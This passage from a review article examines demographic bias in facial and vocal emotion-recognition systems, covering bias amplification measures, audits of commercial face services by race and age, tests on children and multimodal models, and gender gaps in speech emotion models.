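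*Biased Heritage* extended the test to race and to 198 trained models. Stereotypical bias again had the stronger effect, especially when two emotions were skewed in opposite directions. The more strongly a dataset linked group to emotion, as measured by Cramér's V, the larger the model's demographic parity gap tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.70). Biased data also made the models less accurate, raising the error rate by up to 5%, so reducing the bias wouldn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

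These experiments do not show that representation is unimportant, because current measures may miss some of its effects, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn. Their networks were first trained on a general collection of photographs, which may have reduced the effect of leaving out a group. The test images had AffectNet's own labels, so the results concern only perceived emotion.

### How a 20-point gap becomes a 100-point gap

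A model can also link a group to an emotion more strongly than its training labels did, which is called bias amplification. This can happen without a software fault, because the model is trained to be right as often as possible.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 ambiguous faces from each of two groups. Raters labeled 60 of group A's faces and 40 of group B's as angry, and the rest as calm. Suppose also that the person's group is the only useful cue to the label, and that the model must give each face one label. The table compares three rules the model could follow.

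| Rule | A called angry | B called angry | Labels matched, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every face angry | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Call 60 of A and 40 of B angry, chosen at random | 60 | 40 | 104 on average |
| Call all of A angry and none of B | 100 | 0 | 120 |

The second rule reproduces the raters' proportions, but it picks the wrong individuals so often that it is barely more accurate than the first. The third rule is the most accurate available. It calls every face in group A "angry" and every face in group B "calm", which matches the raters' labels 60% of the time in each group. This turns a gap of 20 percentage points in the labels into a gap of 100 in the output. The gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate are also 100 points, because the 40 A faces labelled calm are all called angry and the 40 B faces labelled angry are all missed.

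Reporting a probability would have avoided this. Networks usually learn by minimising a penalty, the log loss, that depends on the probability p they give to "angry". For group A, the average penalty is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), that is, when p = 0.6. By the same calculation, the best value for group B is 0.4. A well-trained model therefore gives every A face a score of 60% and every B face 40%, and the original gap stays at 20 points. The jump to 100 comes afterwards, when someone converts the scores into labels with a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 70% would label nobody angry, and one of 30% would label everybody angry. No threshold gives back 60 and 40, because all the faces in a group have the same score. The probabilities are not free of bias either, since they keep whatever bias the raters had.

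In a real dataset, many faces are clear enough to classify without using group. Suppose that a fifth of each group's faces are ambiguous, and that 60% of the ambiguous faces in group A and 40% of those in group B are labeled angry. Suppose also that half of the clear faces in each group are angry, and that the model classifies all of these correctly but gives every ambiguous face its group's more common label. Then 52% of group A and 48% of group B are labeled angry in the data, while the model classifies 60% and 40% as angry. An auditor might dismiss the 4-point gap in the data, but the gap in the model's output is 20 points.

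*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows more generally that, in a family of linear classifiers, even the most accurate classifier possible can over-predict the more common class. This can happen if the features distinguish the classes less well than the classes' overall frequencies do. Removing the over-prediction then always makes the classifier less accurate. In the example above, the more common class differs between the groups, so the over-prediction goes in opposite directions.

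### Measuring amplification

Zhao and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of models that recognise activities and objects in photographs. For each label, they identified the gender that made up more than half of the people with that label in the training data and calculated how much its share grew in the model's output. Men appeared in 70% of the images with keyboards, but in 83% of those where the model predicted a keyboard. Applied to the ambiguous faces, the measure gives 0.40, because group A makes up 60% of the faces that raters called angry and 100% of those that the model labels angry.

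Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several problems with this measure. The dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men could make up most of the people pictured with an object even if women were more likely to appear with it. This was true of ovens, and when the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias. The measure also did not distinguish between a model that predicts the object based on the person's gender and one that predicts the gender based on the object. For keyboards, the bias came from the second kind of prediction. The model predicted men too often in images with keyboards, though it predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men.

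Their directional measure isolates the influence of group on label, which is what matters for affect recognition. For every group a and label t, it uses

Δ_at = P(model assigns t | group a) − P(label is t | group a)

This is how far the model has moved the rate away from the labels. The sign s_at is +1 if a and t occur together in the data more often than they would if unrelated, and −1 otherwise. The measure is the average over all combinations:

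BiasAmp = (1 / (number of groups × number of labels)) × Σ s_at × Δ_at

For the ambiguous faces, the four terms are as follows.

| Group and label | Rate in the labels | Rate in the output | Δ | s | s × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, angry | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 | +1 | 0.40 |
| A, calm | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −1 | 0.40 |
| B, angry | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −1 | 0.40 |
| B, calm | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 | +1 | 0.40 |

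The average is 0.40. The gap grew by 80 points because both groups moved 40 points in opposite directions. Using the model's average probabilities instead of its labels would make every Δ zero, and so the measure would be zero too. A model that called every face angry would score −0.10 because it would erase the gap between the groups, even though it would wrongly call more than half of group B angry.

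*Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, points out that a model can assign a label to men and women at different rates without amplifying bias, if those rates match the training data. For this reason, Wang and Russakovsky think other measures are better for judging whether a system distributes resources fairly.

### When models do not amplify

A model that matched every label would have zero amplification, so anything that makes the labels easier to predict from the face itself should help. A better threshold can also help when scores are spread out. Wang and Russakovsky found that Zhao's model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, although only 71.2% showed men. After they adjusted the threshold to match the true share, amplification on Zhao's measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. They also recommend training a model several times before drawing conclusions, because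 random differences between training runs can affect fairness more than accuracy.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They took small pictures of clothes, animals and everyday objects and inverted the colours of some to create two artificial groups. This let them control exactly how strongly group was linked to class. In one setting, they inverted 30% of the images in one class and 70% of those in the other. They then applied the directional measure to networks trained on these images.

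Models consistently amplified partial links between group and class, usually more as the link grew stronger. When group determined class completely, the link could not be amplified, and networks that sometimes failed to detect the inversion weakened it. Small and very large networks amplified more than mid-sized ones. The small networks probably relied on the easiest cue, while the very large ones could learn the group as an extra cue. The setting that minimised amplification differed slightly from the one that maximised accuracy. Networks trained on very small or very large datasets amplified less than those trained on medium-sized ones.

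The relative difficulty of the two tasks also mattered. Networks amplified the link heavily early in training if group was easier to recognise than class, but weakened it at first if class was easier. In affect recognition, group often seems easier to recognise than emotion. FairFace identifies gender correctly in about 94% of the faces in its own benchmark, while Emo-AffectNet matches only two thirds of AffectNet's emotion labels, although choosing between two genders is easier than choosing among several emotions. The AffectNet experiments also fit this account, since moderate imbalance hurt the recognition of anger, which is hard, much more than that of happiness. But Hall and colleagues did not study faces. Their images included inverted photographs of shoes, which are less related to group than anyone's emotional display is.

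*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives formulas that predict when a model will amplify a bias and when it will reduce it, and compares the predictions with experiments repeated over 25 random starts.

When the training data are perfectly balanced, the directional measure can be zero even if the model has introduced a bias. Suppose that raters call half of the faces in each group angry, but the model calls 70% of group A and 30% of group B angry. The model has created a gap of 40 percentage points. But neither group is linked to anger in the labels, so every sign s_at is −1, the four terms are −0.20, +0.20, +0.20 and −0.20, and the directional measure is zero. Hall and colleagues' finding that models did not amplify bias when the data were unbiased therefore follows partly from the measure they used. According to *DPA* (2024), which proposes a replacement, no earlier measure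 could both show the direction of influence and tell an increase in bias from a decrease when a dataset is balanced. Developers who rebalance their training data and then check for amplification with the directional measure could miss a new bias.

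## What audits of facial systems found

Companies that sell affect recognition systems seldom disclose their training data, so outsiders can rarely count who appears in it and with which emotions, but they can still audit the finished product. In most audits so far, the people photographed were posing, and nobody recorded what they felt. These audits can show that software scores similar faces differently or misses the expression a person was trying to make, but not whether it identified anyone's feelings correctly.

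### Basketball players with the same smile

In an early audit, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran 400 official portraits of NBA basketball players from the 2016–17 season through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Using these portraits held much constant, since the players are all men of similar age, build and dress, and they all look at the camera.

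The players do not all smile equally, however. If the white players happened to smile more, a fair system would rate them as happier. Rhue therefore used coarsened exact matching, sorting the players into bands by how much they smiled and comparing groups only within the same band.

Rhue wrote in The Conversation that, across all the portraits, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft rated them as three times as contemptuous. After the matching, both services were still more likely to assign anger or contempt to Black players than to white players.

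Face++ gave Black players higher average scores for negative emotion than white players with the same smile, no matter how wide the smile was. Microsoft's service also showed a large gap when expressions were ambiguous, but the gap fell to zero as smiles widened.

Microsoft's pattern resembles the earlier example of a model that labelled ambiguous faces by their group's more common emotion, because a broad smile was enough evidence to override the group. With Face++, race shifted the score even when the expression was clear, as if a Black face were itself some evidence of anger. A Black employee could in principle avoid Microsoft's gap by smiling broadly, an effort white colleagues are spared, but this would not work with Face++. An auditor who used only broadly smiling portraits would have missed the gap in Microsoft's service.

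Rhue illustrated the gap with two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white.

| Score | Collison | Hayward |
|---|---|---|
| Smile (Face++, out of 100) | 48.7 | 48.1 |
| Happy (Face++) | 39.2% | 59.7% |
| Angry (Face++) | 27% | 0.13% |
| Happy (Microsoft) | 93% | 98% |
| Contempt (Microsoft) | a small amount | none |

Face++ measured Collison's smile as very slightly wider than Hayward's but gave him an anger score about 200 times as high. Whether this would have harmed him depends on how an operator used the output. If the software reported only the highest-scoring emotion, it would label both men happy. If it sent an alert whenever anger passed 25%, it would flag only Collison. Microsoft's scores for the two men are so close that few thresholds would separate them. The Face++ difference for this pair is also far larger than the average difference,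 which was twofold.

Matching players on smiles doesn't control for the rest of the face. Two players with equally wide smiles may hold their brows differently, and a lowered brow is a conventional sign of anger. The smile scores in the table also come from Face++, so the comparison depends on Face++ measuring smiles equally well in both groups.

Rhue had no emotion labels from observers and no players' reports of their own emotions, so the audit shows that similar faces received different scores but not whose scores were more accurate. A ratio of two could mean average anger scores of 2% and 1%, or of 40% and 20%, which would have very different consequences. The sample covers only young male athletes in one sport and two racial labels. The results also do not describe products on sale now. Smith Brain Trust's *Is Race a Factor in Facial Recognition Tech?* (2022) notes that Microsoft decided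 in June 2022 to stop using emotion-detection features.

### Posed anger in three commercial services

Kyriakou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion-based Stereotypes in Image Analysis Services*, compared how Amazon Rekognition, Google Vision and Microsoft Computer Vision scored 990 photographs of Black and white people from the Chicago Face Database. The database shows volunteers in identical grey T-shirts against a white background. All of them pose a neutral expression, and some also pose anger, fear and happiness, so the researchers knew the intended expression in each photograph. They found three significant racial differences, all in the anger score.

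| Service and scale | Faces | Average for Black people | Average for white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 0 to 100 | Men posing anger | 57.7 | 39.1 |
| Microsoft, 0 to 1 | Men posing anger | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Amazon, 0 to 100 | Women posing happiness | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Kyriakou and colleagues read these results as support for the stereotype of the "angry black man". In the two results for men, however, the men photographed were posing anger, so a higher score was more accurate. At a given threshold, the services would probably have missed white men's anger more often than Black men's. That is unequal treatment, and in security work it would direct more attention to angry Black men than to equally angry white men. But neither service gave Black men significantly higher anger scores when they looked neutral, happy or afraid. Rhue found a different fault in Face++, which detected anger in men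 who were smiling.

Amazon's system detects some anger in happy women's faces, an error of the kind Rhue described, but the scores are tiny. No ordinary system would report anger at a score of 2.3 out of 100.

Human ratings suggest that the gap came from the software rather than from Black men posing anger more clearly. Kyriakou and colleagues asked workers on a crowdsourcing platform to name the emotion in each photograph. American workers recognised anger in 67% of the photographs of each group of men. Indian workers recognised it in 44% of the photographs of Black men and 50% of those of white men, a difference that was not significant. In Li and colleagues' study, participants recognised anger less often in Black actors than in white actors.

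The human comparison may have left out some of the more biased workers, as Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge, because the platform rejected anyone whose accuracy fell below 70%. The Amazon result for men is close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.008, against 0.0125 after correcting for the number of tests).

Google's service showed no significant difference by race or gender. However, it rates the likelihood of each emotion only in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so its ratings would not reveal a gap as small as the one Amazon's service showed for happy women. The researchers also looked for stereotypes of women as happier or sadder than men and found them in none of the services.

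The services often disagreed about the same face. For one white man with a neutral expression, Amazon returned an anger score of 63 out of 100, Microsoft returned 0.004 out of 1, and Google rated anger very unlikely. For a Black woman, also neutral, Microsoft scored sadness higher than neutrality, while Google rated sorrow unlikely. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, Rhue later ran three commercial services on two further sets of images and again found their scores highly inconsistent with one another. If an employer switches services, different employees may be scored as angry, and an audit of one product is weak evidence about its competitors.

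An audit may be a poor guide to the same product a year later. In the 2020 audit by Kyriakou and colleagues, Amazon's output covered seven emotions but not fear. Amazon had added fear in August 2019, according to Carbone's *Amazon's facial recognition can now detect 'fear'* (2019), so Kyriakou and colleagues probably tested an older version than the one on sale when they published.

### Smiling faces labelled angry or sad

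Researchers can examine an open model's training data as well as audit the model. Khan and Stinson (2025) did both in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, which covers models trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB. Chen and Joo had found gendered "happy" labels in these two web datasets.

Khan and Stinson first checked how many expressions were posed, since the makers of AffectNet and RAF-DB both describe their images as collected "in the wild". There is no standard test for this. They counted a smile as posed if the lip corners rose and the lips parted but the cheeks did not rise. For other expressions, they looked for recognisable actors, single-colour backgrounds like those in stock photography, and people looking straight at the camera under strong artificial light. By these criteria, 46.5% of 381 AffectNet images and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB images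 were posed.

These criteria are rough, because a person can raise their cheeks on purpose and someone in a plain room may be truly upset. Khan and Stinson also sampled equal numbers of faces for each emotion, so the shares do not describe the full datasets, in which happy faces dominate. Even so, a high score on such data partly reflects a model's ability to classify posed expressions, which tend to be easier than spontaneous ones.

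For the racial audit, Khan and Stinson ran two models, one trained on each dataset, on the 108,000 photographs used to train the FairFace classifier. Human annotators had assigned each person to one of seven racial groups by appearance. Khan and Stinson then inspected 2,650 of the images themselves, aiming for 50 from each combination of model, race and predicted emotion, and noted whether each person was smiling or had a neutral face.

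The table covers faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. The last column is the remainder.

| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Any other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

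The share of negative labels that went to smiling faces differed significantly from the share for white people in all of these groups except Latino or Hispanic people. The share that went to neutral faces differed significantly for every group. Middle Eastern people, whom the table omits, did not differ significantly from white people on smiling faces, but 51.4% of their negative labels went to neutral ones. Even for white people, more than half of the negative labels went to smiling or neutral faces, and for Black people the figure was 84%.

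Khan and Stinson assumed that if a model were unbiased, the same share of its negative labels would be wrong for every group. That assumption is too strong, because this share depends on how often each group really looks unhappy in the photographs. A false positive rate would instead measure the share of smiling people who received a negative label.

A model can treat two groups identically and still give a larger share of its negative labels to smiling people in one group than in the other. For example, a model might give a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and 60% of unhappy ones, whatever the person's race. If 1,000 photographs of group A show 700 people smiling and 300 looking unhappy, the model gives 70 + 180 = 250 negative labels, 28% of them to smiling people. If 1,000 photographs of group B show 800 people smiling and 200 looking unhappy, it gives 80 + 120 = 200 negative labels,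 40% of them to smiling people. The gap of 12 percentage points is larger than the 9.6 points between Black and white people in the audit.

Different photographs would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole result, however. By Bayes' rule, among faces with a negative label,

odds of smiling or neutral = (rate of negative labels on smiling and neutral faces / rate on other faces) × odds of smiling or neutral in the collection

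For white people, the odds on the left are 56.1 to 43.9, or about 1.3. For Black people they are 84.2 to 15.8, or about 5.3, roughly four times as high. If the models treated both groups alike, the odds on the right would also have to differ by a factor of four. For example, if 10% of the white people in FairFace had an expression other than a smile or a neutral face, only about 2.6% of the Black people could have one. A difference that large seems unlikely, so some of the gap probably comes from the models. The calculation is approximate because the sample contained similar numbers of each predicted emotion, whatever their real frequencies. Labelling a random sample of FairFace for expression would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

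Khan and Stinson could not tell whether biased annotators had caused the gap, because too few of the images they sampled from the two training datasets (only 4%) showed people with the darkest skin tones.

### Older adults

Race and gender have received more attention than age, but the evidence on age is more consistent. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five open models on FACES, a set of 2,052 studio photographs in which 171 adults pose six expressions. All five models were less accurate on faces of people aged 69 to 80 than on those aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points, and accuracy on middle-aged faces was in between. Kim and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested four commercial systems on the same photographs. Wang reports that all four did best on young adults and worst on older ones.

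Wang tested two of the model designs in two versions, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, which helps separate the effect of the design from that of the training data. The mistakes varied with the training data rather than the design. Models trained on AffectNet read older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time, while those trained on RAF-DB instead lost accuracy on fear, disgust and anger.

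The AffectNet result is more worrying in practice, because a neutral face is what people show most of the time. If the rate carried over from the studio, a system monitoring 100 older residents at rest in a care home would label 62 as sad or angry. This error would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. One of the AffectNet models, QCS, classified 78.2% of all older faces correctly, compared with 92.0% of young ones. AffectNet also doesn't record people's ages, so developers cannot discover an age gap by testing a model on it.

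Part of the gap comes from the faces themselves. The makers of FACES had asked 154 people of different ages to name the expressions, and they were right 8.6 points less often for older faces than for young ones. Wang also trained a simple classifier on how points around the eyes, nose and mouth moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph. The classifier had no data on skin texture, and its measurements allowed for the shape of each person's face at rest. Its accuracy was still 8.3 points lower for older faces, which wrinkles cannot explain. The older adults may have moved their faces less distinctly, and they also differed more from one another in how they posed anger, fear and happiness.

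Subtracting the raters' 8.6 points from the models' 11.7 to 15.2 leaves roughly 3 to 7 points attributable to the software. This split is only approximate because the models could also answer "surprise", which always counted as wrong, and the raters could not. The software did far worse than people on particular expressions.

Whether the raters' share of the gap counts as bias depends on what the score should match. A system that agreed perfectly with observers would accurately record perceived emotion, but it would also reproduce their difficulty with older faces. It would still fail more often for older people who were trying to look happy or who were happy. The photographs cannot be used to test how well it recognizes people who were happy, because the volunteers posed on request.

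The remaining part seems to arise late in the model. Wang kept each network's learned features fixed and retrained only the last layer, which turns features into an emotion. With older faces as training examples, the gap shrank from 11–21 points to 4 or less. The features evidently contained enough information to read older faces, but the original last layer did not use it properly.

### Children

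Tests on children gave a contrary result on race. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five open models trained on AffectNet, including OpenFace 3.0, on several collections of children's faces. The most varied collection, CAFE, has 1,192 images of children aged two to eight, labeled by race. Average accuracy across the models was 61% for white children and 60% for Black children. All five models did worse on South Asian children, averaging 53%, but only ten South Asian children took part, and the researchers call this finding exploratory. They conclude that skin tone does not explain the errors and suggest that South Asian faces may be too rare in the training data.

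The equal accuracy for Black and white children is evidence against a general failure on darker faces. It is weaker evidence against a bias involving anger, because models with equal overall accuracy could still wrongly report anger more often for Black children, as Halberstadt's prospective teachers did. Comparing the rates of wrongly reported anger by race would be a more direct test of whether the models make the same mistake.

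The models' accuracy depended more on the children's expressions than on their group. The models were right about 69% of faces with closed mouths but only 46% of those with open mouths. The two sets of faces showed different mixes of emotions, but a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points remained after the researchers corrected for this. The models labelled 56% of fearful faces as surprised and only 38% as fearful.

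Hallmen and colleagues describe their results as a "child gap", but they say that their design does not isolate the effect of age. Their data do not include adults photographed under the same conditions. On the standard AffectNet test images, which mostly show adults, EmoNet's accuracy was 59.4% and LibreFace's was 43.6%. Both were more accurate on the children in CAFE, at 63.4% and 57.5%. The other three models were less accurate on the children, by 0.7 to 7 percentage points. AffectNet's images come from the web and have disputed labels, which makes them hard to classify, so comparing results on the two datasets shows little about the effect of age.

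Their comparison of posed and unposed expressions is more informative. On 80 studio portraits of children, four of the five models were right at least 88% of the time. On short videos of spontaneous reactions, the models identified the emotion in 30% to 42% of clips. Always answering "happy" would have been right in 34%. The audits of Amazon, Microsoft and Google used studio portraits, as did both tests on older adults, so gaps between groups might be larger or smaller in ordinary footage, where emotions are much harder to identify. If models rely more on a person's group when a face is ambiguous, as Rhue's results for Microsoft suggest, the gaps may well be larger.

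### General-purpose models

There is little evidence on group differences in the multimodal models that now read emotion on request, and most of it is indirect. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on text instead of faces. The researchers took 1,000 written captions of images and made versions that differed only in the person's gender, for example by changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". The models chose from 26 emotions for each caption, and the researchers checked whether each model chose each emotion equally often for men and women.

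Of 155 such comparisons, only four were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. None of the four concerned anger or came from GPT-5 mini. Herbert and colleagues go on to test ways of removing gender bias, but these totals show little sign of it. However, totals can hide changes that cancel out, for example if a model attributed more anger to men in one setting and more to women in another. A caption also leaves out almost everything an affect recognition system measures in a face.

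*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) comes closer to actual use, testing how multimodal models score the intensity of speakers' emotions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error differed significantly between male and female speakers for every model except Qwen 3 Omni Thinking, with differences ranging from 0.011 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 0.08 for Qwen 3 Omni Instruct. An error of 0.01 would rarely matter, but 0.08 could move a borderline speaker across a threshold. In the three most affected models, systematic bias accounted for 36% to 53% of the scoring error for men but only 12% to 19% for women. The subjects were speaking, so their voices may have contributed as well as their faces. Human raters also gave men and women different average intensities, and if that difference was itself a bias, the models' errors added to it.

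Faces alone sway such models in a related task. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face, as expected, in 94% of 600 trials, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so in 96%. Competence is a trait, not an emotion, and these figures do not compare demographic groups. But if a model infers character from a face, permanent features may also influence how it reads a passing expression. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

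### Results by system

The sizes in this table can't be compared across rows, because some audits compared average scores, others compared accuracy, and one compared the share of negative labels given to smiling people. The year listed is the year of the audit.

| System | Year | Groups compared | Direction and size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 2018 | Black and white basketball players | Anger about twice as high for Black players, with a gap at every degree of smiling |
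| Microsoft Face API | 2018 | Black and white basketball players | Contempt about three times as high for Black players; no gap for wide smiles |
| Amazon Rekognition | 2020 | Black and white men posing anger | Anger higher for Black men, 57.7 against 39.1 out of 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 2020 | Black and white women posing happiness | Anger higher for Black women, 2.3 against 0.8 out of 100 |
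| Amazon Rekognition | 2020 | Black and white people, neutral or afraid | No significant gap |
| Microsoft Computer Vision | 2020 | Black and white men posing anger | Anger higher for Black men, 0.42 against 0.18 out of 1 |
| Microsoft Computer Vision | 2020 | Black and white people, neutral, happy or afraid | No significant gap |
| Google Vision | 2020 | Black and white people; men and women | No significant gap |
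| Four commercial systems | 2021 | Young, middle-aged and older adults | All least accurate on older adults |
| Two open models, trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB | 2025 | Black and white people in FairFace | Smiling people received 33.0% of negative labels for Black people, 23.4% for white people |
| Six language models, captions only | 2025 | Men and women | 4 of 155 comparisons significant, fewer than chance would produce |
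| Multimodal models, speakers | 2025 | Men and women | Average error differs by 0.011 to 0.08 out of 1; no significant gap for Qwen 3 Omni Thinking |
| Five open models, trained on AffectNet or RAF-DB | 2026 | Young and older adults | Accuracy 11.7 to 15.2 points lower for older adults |
| Five open models, trained on AffectNet | 2026 | Black and white children | No significant gap, 60% against 61% accuracy |
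| Five open models, trained on AffectNet | 2026 | South Asian and white children | Accuracy lower for South Asian children, 53% against 61%, with only ten South Asian children |

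## What tests of vocal systems found

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of how Cogito, or any other product sold to score the voices of callers or job candidates, treats different groups. Rhue and Kyriakou's team made such comparisons for faces. The available tests of vocal systems mostly cover research models, which often share components with commercial systems but not their training data or thresholds. Most compare only women and men. The work on accent, age and disability that *CO-VADA* (2025) reviews mainly concerns speech recognition, which turns speech into text.

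### Pitch, voice quality and rhythm

Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Men's vocal folds are on average longer than women's and vibrate more slowly, while children's are shorter and vibrate faster. The length of the throat and mouth affects which frequencies they strengthen. Habit also affects pitch. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, cite evidence that some men speak unnaturally low and some women unnaturally high to fit a stereotype.

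People also tend to raise their pitch under stress. Suppose that a crude system reports agitation whenever a speaker's average pitch passes 220 hertz, or vibrations per second. A man who normally speaks at 120 hertz would have to raise his pitch by 83% to trigger it, but a woman who normally speaks at 200 hertz would have to raise hers by only 10%. The system would tend to miss agitation in him and report it in her when she is calm, even though it has no record of anyone's sex. A model that could infer the speaker's sex might do better, because it could compare each pitch with what is usual for that sex. A model is therefore not biased merely because its features contain information about the speaker's group.

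Several studies link jitter, the irregularity of the voice's vibration from one cycle to the next, to anxiety and negative emotion. But Yang and colleagues also cite studies in which jitter was highest among Hispanic women, and in which men who spoke both English and Spanish had more of it than men who spoke only English, while bilingual women had less than women who spoke only English. A model that treats jitter as a sign of anxiety could thus overestimate anxiety in bilingual men and underestimate it in bilingual women.

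The evidence on race is less consistent. In one experiment, listeners who heard full sentences could tell African American from white speakers about 75% of the time. But one comparison of pitch found no difference between the groups, and another found lower pitch only among African American women. Listeners probably also relied on pronunciation and rhythm.

Languages use pitch and rhythm differently. In Mandarin and Cantonese, a change of pitch can turn one word into another, so a model trained on English may mistake a word's pitch for a sign of emotion. Illness also changes the voice. Dysarthria is a loss of control over the speech muscles, caused for example by a stroke or Parkinson's disease. According to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), it often makes a voice hoarse, monotonous or inappropriately loud or soft. Monotonous pitch is also a recognised sign of depression, as are quiet and slow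 speech.

Equipment can also introduce differences. The survey by Lin and colleagues cites evidence that compression on telephone lines degrades women's speech more than men's. Software usually uses the length of a pause to decide when a speaker has finished, so it may cut off someone who pauses longer mid-sentence. An emotion model would then receive only part of what that person said.

### Gender gaps in research models

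Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, ran the first large comparison. They took 15 pretrained speech models, including HuBERT and WavLM, and one conventional set of sound measurements, and trained an emotion classifier on each with six datasets, giving 96 systems. Four of the datasets contain acted speech and two contain podcasts, one in English and one in Mandarin.

They scored each emotion with F1, which combines missed cases and false reports into one number:

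F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false reports + misses)

Most systems scored slightly higher for women overall. The gaps for single emotions were larger and depended more on the dataset than on the pretrained model. With the Mandarin podcasts, F1 was about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech. With the English podcasts, the largest gap was for anger, where most systems scored 8 to 10 points higher for women.

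The conventional measurements produced the smallest average gap between groups, 2.7 points, compared with 4.9 to 6.3 for the pretrained models. This is not a reason to prefer them, because the classifier built on them was also inaccurate, and a system that detects little emotion in anyone's voice has little room to perform differently across groups.

F1 also has a weakness as a measure of bias, because it depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a system detects 70% of happy clips and falsely reports happiness in 20% of the others, whatever the speaker's gender. If 400 of 1,000 clips of women are happy, the system makes 280 correct detections, 120 misses and 120 false reports, for an F1 of 0.70. If only 200 of 1,000 clips of men are happy, it makes 140 correct detections, 60 misses and 160 false reports, for an F1 of 0.56, which is 14 points lower even though both error rates are the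 same for women and men.

Lin, Wu and colleagues found that the gender gap in F1 tended to follow the gender difference in how often each emotion appeared in the data. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 for acted speech and from 0.22 to 0.62 for podcasts. They conclude that unbalanced training data causes much of the bias, which fits the experiments on AffectNet. But if the test clips had the same imbalance as the training clips, part of the correlation would come from how F1 is calculated. Some of the correlations also rest on very few points; the dataset that gave 1.00 has only four emotions.

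The evaluation found little connection between the gender associations in a pretrained model and the gaps in the finished classifier. This contradicts Slaughter and colleagues (2023), who found that such associations carry over. If the newer result holds, a developer cannot judge an emotion classifier's fairness by testing only the pretrained model it was built on.

Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, examined other traits as well as gender. They trained the speech models HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D, a collection of recordings of actors expressing six emotions, and tested them on 1,489 clips. HuBERT was right just under 70% of the time and WavLM 62%. The researchers then fitted a second model to predict the size of the error on each clip from the actor's sex, race, ethnicity and age group, together with 100 of the speech model's own features. The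 weight on each trait shows how strongly it was associated with error after accounting for the other inputs.

In the table, positive weights mean larger errors for men or white actors, and negative weights mean larger errors for women or actors who are not white.

| Emotion | Sex, HuBERT | Sex, WavLM | Race, HuBERT | Race, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.140 | 0.180 | −0.023 | −0.041 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | −0.037 | −0.037 |
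| Disgust | −0.027 | −0.023 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| Anger | −0.004 | −0.025 | −0.075 | −0.060 |
| Sadness | −0.068 | −0.073 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Neutral | −0.057 | −0.058 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The largest weights show that both models made bigger errors on happiness for men. Errors on sadness and neutral speech were bigger for women. Race, ethnicity and age contributed little overall, as Ogunnubi and colleagues note, but for anger, race had the largest weight of the four traits in both models, with bigger errors for actors who were not white.

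That result resembles the findings on faces, but it doesn't show that the models over-reported anger in these voices. The error measure combines missed anger with falsely reported anger, so the models may equally have missed it. The 100 speech features probably also carry information about sex and race, in which case the weights would understate the role of both. The researchers divided the clips at random within each emotion, so the same actor could appear in both the training and the test data. The gaps might differ for unfamiliar speakers, such as callers to a call centre.

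### Whether fairness carries over to another language

A developer may correct a gender gap on one dataset and then sell the system elsewhere. Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, tested whether such a correction carries over to another language, using 49,018 clips from English podcasts and 18,706 from Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. They trained models on the English data, adapted them to Mandarin and measured gender gaps in both languages. They then repeated this after weighting the English training examples to reduce the link between gender and emotion.

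The table shows the results for anger. Zero means equal treatment.

| Gap between women and men | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, original model | 0.380 | 0.534 |
| Demographic parity, reweighted model | 0.159 | 0.321 |
| Equalized odds, original model | 0.384 | 0.459 |
| Equalized odds, reweighted model | 0.168 | 0.416 |

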